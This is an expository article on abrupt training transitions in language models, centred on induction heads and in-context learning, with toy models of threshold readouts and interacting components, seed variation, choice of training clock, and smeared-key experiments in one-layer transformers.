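# Moving a training transition: what changes to architecture and data reveal about abrupt learning

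## Jumps during training and experiments that move them

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, and its average error usually falls smoothly during training. But a network often shows almost no sign of a particular ability for a long time, then picks up most of it in a short stretch of training. That short stretch is called a training transition, or jump. Researchers also use "phase change", "phase transition", "breakthrough" and "emergence" to mean roughly the same thing. If the error hardly falls before the jump, the period before it is called a loss plateau. To find out what produces a jump, researchers alter the training run and check whether the jump comes earlier, later or not at all.

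In the best-known case, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They tracked in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from information earlier in the same input, with no change to the weights. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), it rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of prediction error, and then stayed near that level. During the same period the models formed induction heads, small components that continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

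### The in-context learning score

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. The loss is close to zero if that probability was close to 1, and 4.6 nats if it was 1 in 100. At every training step, the optimizer averages the loss over a batch of text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint can be run as a model, so researchers can use a series of them to trace how the model changed during training.

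The in-context learning score is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, averaged over many texts. Olsson and colleagues also subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. A score of 0.4 means that, on geometric average, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.15, the ratio is under 1.2. The two positions are arbitrary, and other choices gave similar results.

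After the jump, the score is nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so it cancels in the subtraction. The score is therefore useful for detecting whether a model has been through the jump, but it is a poor measure of how well the model uses context overall.

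### How two attention heads complete a pattern

The models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads, several to a layer, move information between positions. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which work on each position separately.

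An attention head computes query, key and value vectors from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position up to that point, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. These weights, called the head's attention pattern, determine how much the head reads from each position. The head then uses them to average the value vectors, which carry the information it moves. Finally, it applies a linear map to this average and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

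Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. B is then a sensible guess for the next token, and two attention heads in different layers can together produce that guess.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at B now holds two pieces of information: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
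2. In the later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second A that matches any position whose preceding token was A. Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B fits the query.
3. The induction head attends to B, picks up B's identity through the value vector, and raises the probability of B as the next token.

This pair is the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues say the central trick is that the head computes its keys from tokens shifted one place back. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens whose order the model cannot have memorized. An ordinary one-layer transformer has no earlier head to do the shifting, so the key at B contains no information about A and the circuit cannot form.

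Random tokens also supply the standard test. The experimenter gives the model a random sequence of length n twice in a row and checks where a head attends during the second pass. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the resulting prefix matching score as

PS = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n,

where α(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. Position i − n + 1 holds the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. A head that always put its full attention there would score 1.

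### What rose together, and what could have caused both

Olsson and colleagues found that prefix matching scores rose sharply in the same window as the in-context learning score. The training loss has a small bump there, the only place where the curve is not convex. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and very little in-context learning. The changes in the models' predictions also fit the circuit. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had occurred before, and worse at "Mrs Potter". An induction head would make the same mistake, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

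More than three quarters of the final in-context learning arises in this window, but the evidence that induction heads account for all of it is weaker than the number of models suggests. The small models have a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. The large models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, at intervals that double. In most of them, checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window, and with so few points two curves can easily seem to rise together. Olsson and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They also place the jump in the small models somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

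Each model was trained only once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so a quirk of the data could in principle have affected every one of them. This is unlikely, because a second set of small models, trained only on internet books, went through the jump in the same way. The learning rate is harder to rule out as a shared cause. It was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the jump in the small models.

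The jump may be the point at which layers first learn to build on one another's output through the residual stream, which is the most interesting candidate for a shared cause. Induction heads need this ability, but many other mechanisms might too. Under this explanation, in-context learning and induction heads would rise together because both depend on the ability, and induction heads might account for only part of the gain in in-context learning. Observing ordinary training runs cannot rule this out.

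### Two readings of a jump

Even a secure link between induction heads and in-context learning would not settle what kind of event the jump is. It may be a reorganization, in which a different internal computation comes to produce the behaviour. Or the same computation may have been improving steadily, but was measured with a threshold readout, which stays near zero until smooth underlying progress passes some level and then moves.

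Accuracy is the standard example because it changes only when the right token ranks first. If a model raises that token from last place, rank 50,257, to second, its accuracy stays the same. Aoyama and colleagues followed a 125-million-parameter model with four measures: the prefix matching score, the contribution of a head's output to the right answer, the average rank of the right token among all candidates, and accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly later than the other measures, as one would expect. But the other three also jumped, so accuracy's threshold explains the short delay but not the abruptness.

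The in-context learning score has no cut-off of this sort either, because it is a difference between two losses. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) report that jumps also persisted on continuous measures in a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanked-out words. The jumps remained when the team plotted progress against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

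A continuous measure does not settle the argument, though. If a behaviour needs several parts at once, each part can improve smoothly while their product stays small and then climbs steeply. Simple mathematical models of the two readings give different predictions about what should move such a climb. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, still consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

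Some evidence for gradual progress comes from the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much individual training samples contributed to induction heads and finds the influential ones spread evenly over the whole run, although the induction score itself jumps. The heads kept developing even when 95 percent of the samples in the critical window were masked. The paper concludes that there is "steady accumulation" up to a critical amount. This seems right as an account of the supply of useful data, and it rules out a special batch of text as the trigger. But it is little evidence that the network itself changes gradually, because useful examples could arrive at a constant rate and still cause an abrupt reorganization once there were enough.

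### Altering the run or ablating the result

To test how much attention heads matter, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each time removing one head from a model and measuring the effect. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. They consider the result only suggestive for models with MLP layers, where heads and MLPs may interact, and they have no ablations for their full-scale models.

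Ablation is performed on a network whose weights no longer change, which limits what it can show about a jump during training. Setting a head's output to zero produces activations that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unusual inputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, in which removing five heads hurt performance on a copying task more than removing matched control heads did. The paper does not claim that the five heads compute induction.

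Chen and colleagues worry that a structure may form early in training, lose its use, and remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes failure, as might happen with a vestigial organ. Even a clean ablation shows only that the finished network depends on the part. A claim about the cause of a jump concerns whether the network needed that part to learn the behaviour.

To test directly whether one change during training drives another, a researcher can train the network again with one thing changed and compare the two runs. Barez and colleagues describe a variant, the forked run, in which both runs continue from the same checkpoint. The difference in when the jump occurs is the timing shift. If induction heads drive the rise in in-context learning, a change that makes the heads form earlier should also make the rise happen earlier. If the heads form earlier but the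 rise happens when it did before, something else made the two coincide in the original runs. If both shift, that is good evidence that the heads drive the rise, but the change may instead have acted on a common cause. A network that is still learning can also find a way around whatever the researcher blocked, a complication that ablation does not have.

Two runs that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and often the data order, will not jump at exactly the same step, so the comparison also needs an estimate of this variation. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the problem by using the same initial weights and data order in all its runs. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training configurations with three seeds each and found little variation in when induction heads appeared. This suggests that the seed alone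 is unlikely to explain large shifts in similar models, though three seeds is a small sample.

### Architecture, components, data

Researchers have changed three kinds of thing, one of which is the architecture. Olsson and colleagues let each key mix in the key of the previous position, so that one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then made the jump, which they otherwise never do.

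Another approach keeps the architecture but holds some of its components fixed. In clamping, the experimenter sets chosen activations to prescribed values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. In freezing, the experimenter keeps chosen weights at fixed values. If the jump comes much sooner when a component is in place from the start, learning that component probably caused the delay. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a related method. It describes the training of a transformer through 19 combined parameters, three of which together make up an induction head, and then trains only those three. The head still forms, and slightly sooner, so the other 16 parameters did not help it form in that setting.

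The third kind of experiment changes the data or how much each token counts in the loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that giving extra weight to the tokens that induction predicts can speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads, depending on when in training the weight is added. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses copying throughout the training of models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters.

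Changes to the data can alter the shape of a jump as well as its timing. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of training passages with repeated word pairs, the prefix matching score climbed more steeply, but they found no significant change in when the climb began. They tested only a few configurations, and the correlation with onset was not small (−0.64), so a modest shift remains possible.

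They found clear shifts when they varied the batch size B (passages per training step) and the context size C (tokens per passage). Their fitted rule for the number of steps before induction heads appear is

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

with T a constant that does not depend on the size of the model. Since each step uses B · C tokens, the number of tokens before the jump is T · B^0.63 · C^0.38. Larger batches thus lower the first number and raise the second. Doubling the batch size brings the jump about 23 percent earlier in training steps and about 55 percent later in tokens, so a timing shift has no direction until one says which of the two is the clock.

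## What gradual progress and interacting components each predict

The timing of a transition can shift because the network learns at a different speed or because what it still has to assemble has changed. Two simple models show how these causes differ. In one, the network progresses steadily, but the measured result changes only when that progress crosses a threshold. In the other, the network must learn several components together. Both models can be solved by hand, so we can change them as an experimenter would change a network and calculate the exact effects.

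### Steady progress behind a strict score

Suppose a network has to produce an answer of 20 tokens, and the score counts the answer only if every token is right. Let q be the probability of getting any one token right, and let it grow with training time t as

q = 1 − exp(−rt),

where r is the learning speed. The remaining error, 1 − q, halves every 0.69/r units of time, from the very start of training. If errors on different tokens are independent, the score is q^20.

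At t = 1/r the network already gets 63 percent of tokens right, but its score is about 0.0001. At 2/r it gets 86 percent right and scores 5 percent. The score reaches one half when q = 0.5^(1/20) = 0.966, which happens at

t = −ln(1 − 0.966)/r = 3.38/r.

Doubling r halves the time to this point, to 1.69/r (where r is the original value), yet the network does what it did before, only faster. The jump also moves if the experimenter leaves the network alone and changes only the length of the answer being scored. The halfway point is 0.69/r for an answer of one token and 4.06/r for an answer of 40.

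Sceptics have made this argument about abilities that appear suddenly as language models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their position that the suddenness is a "mirage" created by metrics with hard thresholds. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replace exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which has no cut-off. In the gradual model this loss equals −ln q. It falls to 0.46 nats at t = 1/r and to 0.15 at 2/r, so most of the improvement is over before the strict score begins to climb. If gradual progress fully explains the jump, the jump should disappear under a measure like this.

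### Components that hold one another back

Some jumps survive a continuous measure, and for these a different model is needed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, extend an earlier model of two interacting vectors to three. The vectors learn by gradient descent, and the loss is low only if their product matches a target. The simplest version shrinks each vector to a single number and sets the target to 1:

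L = (1 − abc)²/2.

The numbers a, b and c might stand for three steps of an induction circuit, such as moving a token's identity forward, matching the query to the key, and copying the result to the output. If any one of them is near zero, the whole product is near zero. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, a changes at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc,

and b and c follow the same rule with the letters exchanged. The speed at which a learns therefore depends on the product of the other two. With all three starting at 0.01, bc is 0.0001 and a barely moves.

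The gradual model also contains a product, since q^20 multiplies 20 factors, but that product appears only in the scoring, and each token improves at its own speed regardless of the others. In the interacting-components model, the product is in the loss, so how fast each component learns depends on the others.

Three components that start equal stay equal, so each follows da/dt = (1 − a³)a². Their product reaches one half when a = 0.794, and the time this takes is the integral of 1/[a²(1 − a³)] from 0.01 to 0.794. The integrand splits into 1/a², which contributes 1/0.01 − 1/0.794 = 98.7, and a/(1 − a³), which contributes 0.4. The total is about 99 units, nearly all of it due to the small starting values.

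If c is fixed at 1 from the start, the product p = ab obeys dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), which gives an ordinary S-shaped curve. It starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half at ½ ln(9999) = 4.6 units. If b and c are both fixed at 1, only a changes, following da/dt = 1 − a. The solution is a = 1 − 0.99e^(−t), which passes one half at ln(1.98) = 0.68 units. The loss is then 0.49e^(−2t), which falls fastest at t = 0 and more and more slowly after that, so there is no plateau.

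The table shows when the score (in the gradual model) or the product (in the component model) reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The last column is the time before reaching 10 percent divided by the time taken to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

| Training run | 10% | 50% | 90% | Wait ÷ rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress, r = 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.73 |
| Gradual progress, r = 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
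| Three components learning | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 49 |
| Three components, double speed | 49.0 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 49 |
| One fixed, two learning | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Two fixed, one learning | 0.1 | 0.68 | 2.3 | 0.04 |

Fixing components removes the wait before the rise but hardly changes how long the rise takes, which is about two units in every run at normal speed. Singh and colleagues see the same order in their vector version. The curve has a plateau and a jump when no vector is clamped, a shorter plateau when one is clamped, and a plain exponential decline only when two are clamped.

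They also prove that the plateau comes from a saddle point where all the vectors are zero. The gradient vanishes there, although the loss can still fall in some directions. A small step of size ε in one of those directions lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε² with two vectors and ε³ with three, so each extra component makes the region harder to leave. In the version with single numbers, a fourth component would lengthen the wait from 99 units to about 5,000.

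No component changes suddenly here. During the wait, a is very nearly 1/(100 − t), so it rises smoothly but at an increasing rate, reaching 0.02 at t = 50 and 0.1 at t = 90. Both models have smoothly changing components, so finding them beneath a jump does not show that gradual progress explains it. Tracking one component during an ordinary run can also mislead in the other direction. When Singh and colleagues followed one vector through unclamped training, its progress also looked like a jump, because the growth of the other two sped it up.

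The sizes of these shifts should not be expected to match those in real networks, because they depend on the starting values and the optimizer. If all three numbers start at 0.5, the product reaches one half after about one unit and there is hardly any plateau. Most transformers train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size and so gives weak gradients larger steps. In the extreme case, where every component moves by the same amount at each step, fixing one of the three brings the halfway point forward by 11 percent instead of 95. Noise between batches keeps Adam from reaching this extreme, but how close it gets varies with the setup. The predictions that should still hold are about the pattern of the shifts, and Singh and colleagues, who used Adam, found much shorter plateaus when they clamped parts of a real induction circuit.

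### Telling a component from a change of speed

A change that only makes the network learn k times faster replaces t with kt in every equation, so every event in the run comes k times sooner in both models. An earlier jump is therefore compatible with either model. Distinguishing them requires an effect that a uniform speedup could not produce, whatever the value of k.

The shape of the learning curve is the easiest prediction to check. If training simply runs faster, the wait and the rise shrink by the same factor, and on a logarithmic time axis the curve shifts sideways without changing shape. The ratio in the table then stays at 0.73 or at 49, whereas fixing a component lowers it from 49 to 1.6. The comparison works only if both runs use the same score, because changing the number of tokens in an exact-match answer also changes the ratio.

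Dose means supplying part of a component and measuring how the curve changes. Here c starts at a higher value and keeps learning, while a and b start at 0.01 as before. The curve reaches its halfway point at 29 units when c starts at 0.1, at 8.3 when c starts at 0.5, and at 4.4 when c starts at 1. The first tenth of the component therefore removes 70 percent of the delay, but the rise still takes between 1.6 and 2 units in each case. Gradually raising the learning speed also shifts the curve gradually, but the delay multiplied by the speed stays constant, and the rise shortens along with the delay.

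Combining two alterations shows whether they act on parts that depend on each other. Independent speed-ups multiply, so two that each halve the time to the jump make it four times earlier together. Their effects add on a logarithmic scale. In the component model, fixing c makes the jump 21.5 times earlier. If fixing b independently did the same, fixing both would make the jump 464 times earlier, with the halfway point at 0.21 units. The actual factor is 145, with the halfway point at 0.68 units. Fixing b gains less once c is fixed because b then delays less of the learning.

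To test for selectivity, the experimenter must measure how each component learns by itself, with the others supplied. A change that makes one component harder to learn should slow only that component, whereas a general slowdown affects all of them. Singh and colleagues report such a case, in which more image classes slowed the matching part of the circuit and more labels slowed the copying part. A change that shifts one behaviour and not another is weaker evidence, because extra training examples for one task could raise r for that task alone, with no components involved.

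The last test is whether an alteration makes a jump possible or impossible. Holding c at zero sets the gradients of a and b to zero, so the product never rises. Multiplying the learning speed by any positive k only moves the jump from time t to t/k. In practice, a training run may end before a late jump arrives. Holding c at its starting value of 0.01 delays the point where the product reaches one half to about 691 units, so a run that stopped at 500 would look like one in which the jump could not happen. Showing that a jump is impossible therefore takes a separate argument that the altered network cannot represent the solution, like the one that rules out an ordinary induction circuit in a single layer.

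Supplying parts also makes the jump come earlier under gradual progress, but by much less than in the component model. If the network gets 10 of the 20 tokens right from the start, the halfway point moves from 3.38/r to 2.70/r, and the other 10 tokens improve no faster than before. In the component model, supplying one part speeds up the learning of the others, which is the effect all these tests are designed to detect.

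Even a large shift does not show that a single component is the bottleneck. The three numbers in the model, a, b and c, are interchangeable, and fixing any one of them brings the jump forward by 95 percent. An experimenter who fixed only c might conclude that it was the component delaying training, although a and b delayed it just as much. Identifying a single bottleneck requires fixing each component in turn.

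The tests also do not settle by themselves whether the network reorganized. In the component model, the same expression, abc, produces the output throughout training, at first with almost no effect and later with full effect. The timing of the jump does not show whether a network relied on some other computation during the plateau.

### Jump times vary between seeds

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows when the unaltered run would have jumped. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, show that this timing can be uncertain. They examined Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and with ten seeds per size. In one test, the model reads a string of numbers ending in 9, then the same string without the final 9, which it has to supply.

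The ten runs of a given size learned this at widely scattered points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but some of the smaller models had not by the end of their 143,000 steps. A single altered run could therefore differ greatly from a single unaltered one even if the alteration had no effect.

Baherwani and colleagues estimate the jump time as the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which the right token ranks first and the checkpoint before it. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is nearly as long as the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. At that spacing, a rise that took 50 steps and one that took 900 would look equally abrupt.

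Whether the right token ranks first is also a threshold measure, so the team plotted the token's probability too, which still jumped. Probability is a better measure, but it can still make gradual progress look abrupt, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers the loss by 6.9 nats but is invisible on an ordinary plot of probability. A plot of the loss would be more convincing.

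Performance on different prompts for the same task also jumped at different steps. When the team tried several copying prompts, only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter models could do all of them. Aoyama and colleagues may have found so little variation between seeds because their score averages the attention of heads over random sequences, whereas a single prompt has its own quirks and the right token must score higher than every other token. The models and training setups also differed, so this is only a partial explanation.

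The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on how much jump times vary between seeds. If jump times have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the averages of n altered and n unaltered runs has a standard error of s√(2/n). To be two standard errors from zero, a shift must exceed about 1.4s with four runs on each side, or about 0.9s with ten.

Runs that never jump have no jump time, so they are left out of the average. If an alteration has no effect on quick runs but stops slow ones from jumping before training ends, the average jump time will be earlier and the alteration will look helpful. It is safer to report how many runs jumped by each point in training. Averaging the training curves can also mislead, because ten abrupt rises at different times give a smooth average. A team that plots only the average may conclude that learning was gradual.

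Zhao and colleagues studied far more seeds, but they measured final performance rather than the timing of the jump. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: models that could handle the longer sums and models that mostly could not. The clusters remained when the team measured the highest loss on any token instead of exact match.

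As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly changed gradually, although successes first appeared abruptly when models went from two layers to three. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seed.

The same thing happened in a pretrained model. The team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the data, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, some runs still failed this way, while others reached the 25 percent expected from guessing or did better.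 When questions made up more than 20 percent of the data, all 80 runs scored at about chance or higher. Reinitializing two layers takes less compute than training from scratch but only approximates it, so the exact proportions may not carry over.

Runs can end training in two clusters because each jumps at a random time and training stops before some have jumped, or because they find different solutions. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences that separate the rules, most six-layer models ended at 100 percent and some ended at zero. A model at zero consistently applies the word-order rule, so it has found a different solution and is not simply late. A change that alters how many runs succeed may therefore affect which solution they find rather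 than when they jump.

### Steps, tokens and compute

Aoyama and colleagues found that changing the batch size can make a jump come earlier when measured in training steps but later when measured in tokens. The same ambiguity arises whenever a change adds training. Baherwani and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before training them on ordinary text. One set of sequences came from cellular automata, grids of cells that update according to the state of their neighbours. Counted from the start of training on ordinary text, models that had seen these sequences learned to repeat text from the context earlier than models trained from scratch.

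The advantage remained when the team counted the extra tokens, because the first stage used only 164 million tokens, compared with 10 billion in the language stage. But the first stage used very small batches and took 5,000 steps, as many as the whole language stage. When the steps from both stages are counted, the treated models jumped later than the untreated ones. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only four seeds.

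Measuring by compute can give a different answer from both. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with 410 million parameters jumps earlier in compute than a model with 160 million only if it takes less than 39 percent as many steps. Some of the clamps that Singh and colleagues used also add compute because they require running the network twice per step, but their clamped runs still finished sooner because they needed far fewer examples.

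The t in the two models above doesn't exactly match any of these clocks. Under plain gradient descent, t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Language models usually start with a low rate and raise it, which took the first 1,430 steps in the 160-million-parameter runs. If the increase was linear, those steps added only as much to t as 715 steps at the full rate. A change that delays a jump from the middle of this phase to its end therefore delays it by more steps than a change that causes the same delay in t later in training.

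The simplest remedy is to give both runs the same batch size, context length and learning-rate schedule, so that equal numbers of steps mean equal numbers of tokens. When the alteration makes that impossible, it helps to compare the time of the jump with that of another milestone in the same run that the alteration should not directly affect. If the alteration only speeds up or slows down training overall, both times change but their order and ratio stay the same.

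### Comparing model families

Researchers can also compare existing models, which costs much less than training their own pairs. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed attention heads through the public checkpoints of three models, each with about one billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense transformers, which use all their weights on every token. OLMoE is a mixture of experts with seven billion parameters, of which it uses about one billion for any given token. According to Xu, Pythia was trained on a text collection called The Pile, and the other two on one called DCLM.

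Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. The table shows when each model first had three such heads.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen, in tokens | 6.3 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Previous checkpoint examined | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | none |
| First seen, in steps | 3,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
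| First seen, as a share of the run | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Pythia and OLMo differ in architecture as well as data, so the first row can't show that The Pile alone brings induction heads forward by a factor of three or four. The two models follow different transformer designs, and OLMo has 256 attention heads to Pythia's 128. Xu writes in the introduction that the models "factorize cleanly", with Pythia and OLMo differing in data and OLMo and OLMoE in architecture. But Xu later acknowledges, when discussing another kind of head, that differences in timing between the models vary with both data and architecture, and that the study does not separate the two.

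The comparison between OLMo and OLMoE is even weaker. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains the heads, so they could have formed at any time before that. OLMo's formed somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell which model formed them first. The comparison also depends on whether training is measured in tokens or steps, because OLMoE processes about twice as many tokens per step. If formation is measured as a share of the whole run, Pythia goes from first to last, only because its training was much shorter.

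Each model was also trained only once, as Xu points out. Baherwani and colleagues found that results varied between seeds of the same model, so a difference between two single runs could be partly chance. The comparison establishes only that, in these runs, Pythia had three induction heads by 6.3 billion tokens and OLMo did not yet have them at 10 billion. Finding the reason would take new runs that change either the data or the architecture and keep the other fixed, with several seeds of each.

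Comparisons within each model avoid these confounds and bear more directly on reorganization. Xu found that the heads that performed induction when it first appeared were largely not those that performed it at the end. The two sets shared only about a third of their combined members. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint had almost entirely lost the pattern by the last. In Pythia, removing the heads that later faded lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10 percentage points when those heads first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. The final model solved only 4 to 5 percent of that test, so its accuracy had little room to fall, but removing its current induction heads still lowered it by 3.8 points. A network can therefore change which parts carry out a behaviour long after the jump, without a second jump.

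## Letting a one-layer transformer form an induction circuit

Pythia and OLMo differ in several ways at once, so no one can say which difference made induction heads form earlier in one of them. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one small operation inside the attention heads and keeping the training data, schedule and model dimensions the same. The change gives a head information it would otherwise have to get from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause in-context learning to jump, a one-layer transformer with this change should show the jump too.

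### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at B carries no information about the preceding token, so it is the same in X A B C A, where B follows A, as in X D B C A, where B follows D. A head at the final A therefore cannot favour B in the first text only.

A single layer can still use earlier text to raise the probability of any token that has already appeared. It can also learn skip-trigrams, which are fixed rules that combine one earlier token with the current one to predict the next. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", then "mind" becomes more likely. Singh and colleagues found that, early in training, first-layer heads in their two-layer model lowered the loss directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams. By the time induction had formed, the model had reorganized so that removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01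 percentage points.

### A lower bound on the size of one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer needs to be very large to perform induction exactly. In their version of the task, the model must output, for every token in a sequence, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads and embedding width m, and rounding its internal numbers to p bits does not change its answers. If it solves the task for all sequences of length n over a three-symbol alphabet, then

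hmp ≥ (n − 1)/(2C),

where C is a constant. The required size therefore grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits, because Bob might want any of them. Bob puts a marker e_i before each bit f_i, using "?" for the bit he wants and 0 for the others. This gives the sequence e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?, and induction at the final "?" outputs the bit Bob wants.

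In a one-layer transformer, each position's contribution to the result depends only on its own token. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without seeing Bob's markers and send him the totals, which take about Chmp bits. Bob adds the contributions of his markers and gets the transformer's answer. The message must contain at least k bits and n = 2k + 1, so the bound follows.

A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows with the logarithm of n. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for rules that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

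The bound is much less restrictive at the sizes people train. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, a width of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, their hmp is about 147,000. The proof rounds each number that Alice sends to 3p bits, so C is at least 3 and the minimum hmp that the theorem requires is at most about 1,400. Extending the argument to a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would raise this minimum at most sixteenfold, still too little to rule out these models. The theorem explains why induction is inefficient in one layer, but it does not prove that these one-layer models could never have learned it; experiments showed that they did not.

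The proof, like the informal argument, relies on each key depending only on its own token. If a key mixed two neighbouring tokens, it would combine one of Alice's bits with one of Bob's markers, and Alice could no longer compute her totals alone.

### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made exactly this change and called the result a smeared key. Each head replaces its key at position j with

k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁, where s = sigmoid(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α)).

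Training adjusts α separately for each head, so a head can use its ordinary keys (s near 1), use only the previous token's key (s near 0) or mix the two. The first token keeps its ordinary key. The modification does not affect queries or values, and it adds only 12 parameters to a layer with 12 heads.

Take X A B C A again, and suppose a query and a key have a score of 8 if they come from the same token and 0 otherwise. Because the score is a dot product, smearing the keys mixes the scores in the same proportions. With s = 0.25, the last A's query has a score of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 8 = 6 at B and 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0 = 2 at each A. After the softmax, the last A attends to the five positions as follows.

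| s | X | first A | B | C | last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary key) | 0.02% | 49.97% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 49.97% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 32.9% | 32.9% | 0.6% | 32.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 96.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With ordinary keys, the head attends to the two As and would copy A. With s = 0.25, which requires only a moderate α of −1.1, it puts nearly all its attention on B. The value at B still encodes B, so the head copies the right token.

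The model still has to learn to match queries with keys and to turn the value it reads into a prediction. In the component model described earlier, this change makes one of the three components very easy to learn, so the plateau should become shorter but a jump should remain.

### The jump in one- and two-layer models

Olsson and colleagues reason that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the abrupt improvement in in-context learning, and deeper models might show it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

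The results fit the first explanation. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the jump, which ordinary one-layer models never did in about 10 billion tokens of training. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models, and the timing of induction heads and in-context learning shifted together. Each model with smeared keys had an ordinary counterpart trained the same way, and closely spaced checkpoints made the timing fairly precise.

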